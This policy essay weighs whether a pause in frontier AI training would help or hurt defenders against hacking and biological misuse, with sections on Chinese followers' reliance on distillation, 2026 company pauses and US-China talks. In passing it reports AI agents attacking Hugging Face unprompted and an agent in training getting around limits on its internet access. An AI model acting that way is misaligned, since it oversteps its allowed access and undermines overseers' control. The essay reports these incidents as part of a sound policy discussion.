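Suppose an open model would cause 100 successful attacks a month against unprepared defenders, and each month of preparation reduces that number by 10. Without a pause, the open model causes 40 attacks a month from July, or 240 by the end of the year. With a pause, the total is 120 if the followers copy and 420 if they are independent. If half the delay reaches the followers, the total is about 248, so the pause reduces attacks only if at least slightly more than half of the delay reaches them.

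The figures are invented, and they leave out some benefits of a pause. Defenders keep fixing weaknesses after an open model appears, so losing a month of preparation does less lasting damage than the example assumes. A pause would also postpone misuse of the closed model, which matters because several hacking groups have done much of their work with Claude.

The length of the pause matters too. If the leaders stopped for nine months and the followers advanced independently, an open model would have the ability in July, and the closed models would not have it until October. Defenders would have no time to prepare before the open model had the ability, and nobody could withdraw the world's most capable model. Followers that depended entirely on copying the leaders could never overtake them.

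A pause in training could shorten defenders' window to prepare only for abilities that the next closed models would have brought. Throughout the pause, defenders could use models such as OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, which can already take over UK AISI's hardened test network. The leading developers could even lengthen the preparation by giving more defenders access.

A pause is easier to justify for biological weapons than for hacking, as long as it delays the followers at all. In the earlier vaccine example, cutting the warning from six months to three would lengthen the time people are exposed only from 18 months to 21. Neither warning is long enough to help much, so when the open model arrives matters more than how much warning it comes with.

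### Would the followers slow down?

Anthropic's explanation of why Chinese developers stay close behind supports both cases. The Decoder's *Anthropic frames AI competition with China as a now or never moment* reports that the company blames distillation through thousands of fake accounts, as well as smuggled chips and computing power rented abroad. If distillation is the main cause, a pause by American companies would leave the followers with nothing newer to copy. But the followers could still use their chips and rented computing power during a pause, so to the extent that computing power explains the short lag, they would keep advancing.

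Anthropic also claims that China cannot catch up with the American frontier through distillation, which supports the copying case. Anthropic has an interest in this claim because it owns some of the models that others distil and wants the government to act against distillation.

China's shortage of chips also suggests that its developers would struggle to make up for the loss of the leaders' example with their own research. Anthropic cites an analysis that put Huawei's total computing capacity at 4% of Nvidia's in 2026 and 2% in 2027. Amodei concludes that China cannot build more powerful models than the United States without American chips. The shortage limits how far Chinese developers could get on their own, but not how quickly they could close the gap of a few months with the leaders.

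GLM-5.3 is the best evidence that the followers can improve independently of the frontier developers. Its hacking ability rose sharply through practice on a base model that Z.ai already had, and this kind of practice would continue during a pause. The followers could also still use public tests to set targets, including levels that closed models have already reached.

For hacking, a short pause would probably delay open models by less than its full length, and it is uncertain whether the delay would be more than half that length. A longer pause might delay them more, because their developers would eventually need a larger base model and the chips to train it. In biology, a computer cannot quickly check each attempt, so these developers may depend more on what they can copy from frontier models.

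### The calls and pauses of 2026

In the second half of 2026, many people in the industry called for a slowdown. According to mtslive's *America First*, the "Pacing the Frontier" letter in July prompted a debate about slowing AI progress so that alignment research, and perhaps the economy, could catch up. In September, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that "we must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models."

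Amodei wanted to slow down at that moment because AI had begun to speed up the building of its own successors and because OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face unprompted. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a similar group of agents could take over much of the internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. He listed misuse among AI's risks, but neither of these reasons concerned deliberate misuse. He thought an extra year or two spent on alignment could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. That would help most against AI that acts on its own, and might do little to stop a criminal with an open-weight model.

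His plan had three steps. Outside evaluators would work inside each frontier company, with access like an employee's. Companies in democracies would agree on common safety standards and limits to the speed of progress. Governments would then try to reach agreements with authoritarian states. Anthropic committed to the first step by itself, and OpenAI's Sam Altman soon made the same commitment. Alberto reports that Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, also supported the proposal.

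OpenAI had already paused some of its work. In August it said it had paused for two weeks the reinforcement learning that prepares models for deployment. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident* adds that OpenAI kept its largest planned training run of this type on hold, and paused work on its Astra model until it met stricter security controls. The company restarted the large run on 28 August. Four days later, it announced in *Path to Astra* that Astra had reached the "Critical" level for hacking, meaning that with the right tools the model could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems by itself.

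Anthropic's pauses were narrower. In a post at the end of August, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, the company said it had halted hacking tests run by outside partners and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. OpenAI paused again in September, after an agent in training got around limits on its internet access. Reuters then reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which was due in October. But OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra in November, so customers did not wait long for a stronger model.

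These pauses were too short to reveal much about the followers. A two-week pause is short compared with the three-month difference between UK AISI's estimates of the lag for different types of attack. AISI made those estimates in July, before the August pauses, and found that the lag had already narrowed from 2025, when the leaders were working at full speed. GLM-5.3 came out during OpenAI's August pause, but Z.ai must have trained it earlier. Kimi K3.1 Pro caught up with Claude Fable 5.1 unusually quickly that autumn, but a single comparison on a general index cannot show whether the pauses contributed.

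A longer pause would help test whether the followers depend on copying the leaders. If the leaders stopped for six months and open models kept improving as fast as before, that would be strong evidence that the followers do not. Researchers would have to compare dates as well as scores, because even followers that only copy would get closer to the leaders' scores during a pause while they caught up with models the leaders had already released.

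In November, Amodei proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that new laws include "speed limits" to stop AI from fully taking over its own improvement, but he called a complete halt "both infeasible and undesirable". The American congresswoman Yassamin Ansari disagreed and called on Congress to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence. Mowshowitz thinks even the existing commitments have weakened in practice, since companies have not given the embedded evaluators everything an employee can see.

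### The case for keeping a lead

The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* quotes Scott Bessent, the American treasury secretary, as saying that American companies need to stay ahead because a lead is the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks. His argument fits the independent case in the example, where a pause gives defenders less time to prepare and no benefit.

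But a lead protects people only if defenders can use the leading models. Criminals would also still have GLM-5.3 even if American developers built a stronger model.

Amodei thinks that a company at the front has more influence over its rivals' safety practices, but admits that "being ahead also accelerates the field". He counts on what he calls a race to the top, in which companies compete for staff and customers by being responsible. For example, he says that when recruits tell a rival they chose Anthropic for some safety practice, the rival becomes more interested in that practice. Mowshowitz agrees that this happens, but does not think it makes up for speeding up the field if the best practices are still not good enough.

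Amodei wants a lead mainly to guard against authoritarian governments, not criminals. Anthropic's *2028 AI leadership* argues that democracies must stay ahead to shape the rules for AI, and that their advantage in computing power makes this possible. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but thinks Amodei asserts the danger of a Chinese lead more than he demonstrates it. Bauschard asks how a small advantage in one model would become military domination, and why manufacturing, energy and alliances would count for so little.

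A country with a large lead can also give some of it up and stay ahead. America First asks whether the United States could slow down alone, since the case for waiting on other countries assumes that China might otherwise overtake it. Mowshowitz likewise believes the lead is big enough to make the China objection fairly weak. For misuse, though, a pause can do harm even if the United States stays ahead. Cutting its lead from six months to three would halve the time defenders have.

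Slowing the followers as well would reduce this effect. If American chip controls delayed independent followers by two months in the example, open models would arrive in September, and a three-month pause would leave a five-month window. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that Amodei wants such controls and better protection against model theft alongside any slowdown.

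### Slowing down together

If American and Chinese developers all paused for three months, open models would arrive three months later and defenders would keep their six months, as in the copying case. This would be true whether or not the followers learn from the leaders, so a joint slowdown would avoid most of the uncertainty about distillation.

It is hard to make sure that both sides comply. Outside evaluators working at OpenAI could notice a secret training run there but not one in Beijing. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that racing encourages secrecy and makes it harder for the United States and China to cooperate on safety. If Fudenberg and Koh are right about hidden capabilities, a race would weaken the trust that both countries need to end it.

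The first official reactions to Amodei's essay were hostile. Trump rejected the idea of slowing down. The Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, called the essay an attempt to hold back China's AI through technological barriers and regulatory monopolies. Amodei's insistence on chip controls gives Chinese officials some reason to read it that way.

Later that month the two governments did agree to talk. The White House said that a new dialogue on AI would meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). By China's account, the two sides will also set up a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other (Mint, *US-China AI hotline?*).

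The planned US-China AI incident channel could cover misuse. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution said incidents might include deliberate attacks using AI as well as research accidents. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, said each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents, and the two would then have to agree on which were serious enough to share. Chris McGuire, a former American security official, thought the September results might already be close to the most the relationship could bear.

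Bessent said in November that he also expected the countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) by Sputnik, a Russian state outlet. Such exchanges could matter more for open weights than a hotline, because a hotline is used only after something has gone wrong. Amodei argues that safety testing has to be global to be effective. He thinks China might cooperate at least on preventing biological weapons, since a pandemic would threaten it too.

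Neither the American nor the Chinese government has publicly committed to slowing its developers, and Trump says that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI, but no written statement from the talks mentions this, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reports that the leaders promised more cooperation on AI but announced no major breakthrough. China was threatening at the time to retaliate against the new American chip controls.
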